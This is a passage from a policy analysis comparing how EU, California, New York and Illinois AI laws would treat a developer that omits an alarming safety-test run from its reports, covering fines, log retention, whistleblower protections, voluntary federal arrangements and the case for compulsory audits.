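The Attorney General could also argue that a report without the first run is incomplete, even if no sentence in it is misleading, because large developers have to publish at least a summary of their risk assessment results. Failure to publish a "compliant document" is a separate violation. The Attorney General would have to show that the first run was part of the assessment, which the developer would deny.

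SB 53 also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Even if an engineer honestly believed that the strong prompt was unrealistic, the company would still have to show that it was reasonable to publish the second run without mentioning the first. An email that said "try again with a simpler prompt" would weaken that defence, but only if the company had kept it.

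The EU's wording is better suited to omissions. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission asked for every run of the exercise and the company supplied only one, the reply would be incomplete, whatever the company thought of the other run. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking its duties under the Act, and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

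The maximum penalties are very different:

- **European Union:** 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **California:** $1 million per violation.
- **New York and Illinois:** $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe a fine of €300 million in Europe. In California, the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. The Attorney General might count several misleading sentences as several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. But the fine itself is unlikely to change many decisions about whether to delay a release.

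Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk. New York also has a fine of $1,000 a day for companies that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026). That statement identifies the developer and its owners, so the fine wouldn't apply to a missing test.

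### Who can report it

Regulators will probably learn about the first run only if someone tells them. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the exercise probably qualifies. A colleague in another department who saw the log may not, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect him.

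An employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

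But SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people she can tell. If she described the first run to METR instead of the Attorney General, she could not rely on this protection. She might also hesitate because the law is unclear on whether hiding the run is illegal. The "reasonable cause" standard helps, since she does not have to be right about the law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report are excluded from that briefing. Under this rule, Thiokol's engineers could have reached the company's board, but a quarterly briefing would have come too late to stop a launch the next morning. Illinois has nearly the same rules, and employees there can also report to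 the state's emergency management agency.

New York's final law has no whistleblower section. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) provides that the law does not limit rights people have under other laws, so the state's general labour law still applies. That law protects people who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and covers many independent contractors. A freelance tester could therefore be better protected in New York than under SB 53, which refers only to employees.

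EU whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn about a violation through work, including, in some circumstances, those who go public. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. It is less clear how much the rules would help an engineer employed in San Francisco, since national laws in EU countries provide the remedies.

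### The case under each law

| Rules | Must the developer keep the first run? | Would anyone outside see it? | What could follow? | Who can report it with protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, company signed the Code | Yes, for at least ten years, if relevant to the risk | Yes, the AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model | Employees, contractors and others; **unclear** for staff outside the EU |
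| EU AI Act, company did not sign | **Unclear** whether "results" means every run | If the Commission asks for it | The same | The same |
| California SB 53 | No, unless the company's framework requires it | **Unclear** whether the public summary must mention it | Up to $1 million if the report is misleading or incomplete; **unclear** for an omission | Safety staff; others under general law |
| New York RAISE Act | No, with the same exception | **Unclear**, as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; **unclear** for an omission | Employees and many contractors, under general law |
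| Illinois SB 315 | No, with the same exception | From 2028 the auditor, if she asks and the log survives | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; **unclear** for an omission | Safety staff; others under general law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Only if the company hires an auditor and shows her | Nothing for the developer; a bad auditor may lose her registration | The auditor's own staff, about the auditor's violations |

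The developer faces the greatest legal risk in Europe, particularly if it signed the Code. In the American states, its safest course would be to delete the first run early and describe the second one accurately. The lack of a duty to keep logs is therefore a more serious gap than the small fines, because larger fines wouldn't help an Attorney General who couldn't prove that the first run took place.

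### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

Federal oversight of developers has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step. A developer that did not want to discuss its first test run could decline the review.

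The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. If a company advertised that it followed the accord and then hid results from its auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might treat this as deceptive, because the law it enforces covers misleading omissions as well as false claims. This would be an indirect way to punish a company for leaving out a hacking run, and it would depend on what the company had told its customers.

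Congress has not replaced the state laws with a federal one. If it does, SB 53 will no longer apply wherever federal law overrides it. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard includes audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer under any of these laws for leaving out a test result. It is too early to conclude much from that, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

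California's law has been in force for nearly a year. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the safety incidents reported to it, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. These summaries may show whether employees are using the reporting channel, but the first run might not appear in either, because an alarming test result is not by itself a "critical safety incident".

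### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that the other rules rely on documents the developer wrote. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told California lawmakers that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. A legal duty also prevents developers from withdrawing unnoticed, as companies could in METR's review of four developers, because readers will know when an Illinois report is due.

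The strongest objection to these audits is that nobody has agreed on how to do them. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for tests of dangerous capabilities. AB 1405 is more realistic because it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

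Supporters can answer that standards tend to develop through practice, and that there is time to write some before audits start in 2028. Few people would have a reason to write standards if no company had to buy an audit. This is a reasonable argument for starting with modest audits, but it gives readers no reason to trust the early ones very much.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that industry groups also worried about cost when lawmakers considered an early version of the bill. Cost is a fair concern for a start-up, but the Illinois duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, a limited audit would cost at most 0.12% of such a company's revenue. Finding enough qualified auditors without ties to the companies will probably be harder than paying for the audits.

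A compulsory audit may not establish whether a model is safe. In Illinois, the auditor only has to assess whether the developer followed the Act and its own framework. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, while one that promised to report every run might fail over a single missing log. Readers who saw only whether each company had "substantially complied" would misjudge which had been more careful. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

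Companies may also want audits as protection against lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed an early version of that bill that would have made developers immune from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model. Under that version, a company that hid the first run from its certifier might have escaped liability for the attack it had been warned about. Under the law Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim, so the victims could still use the first run as evidence if they found it.
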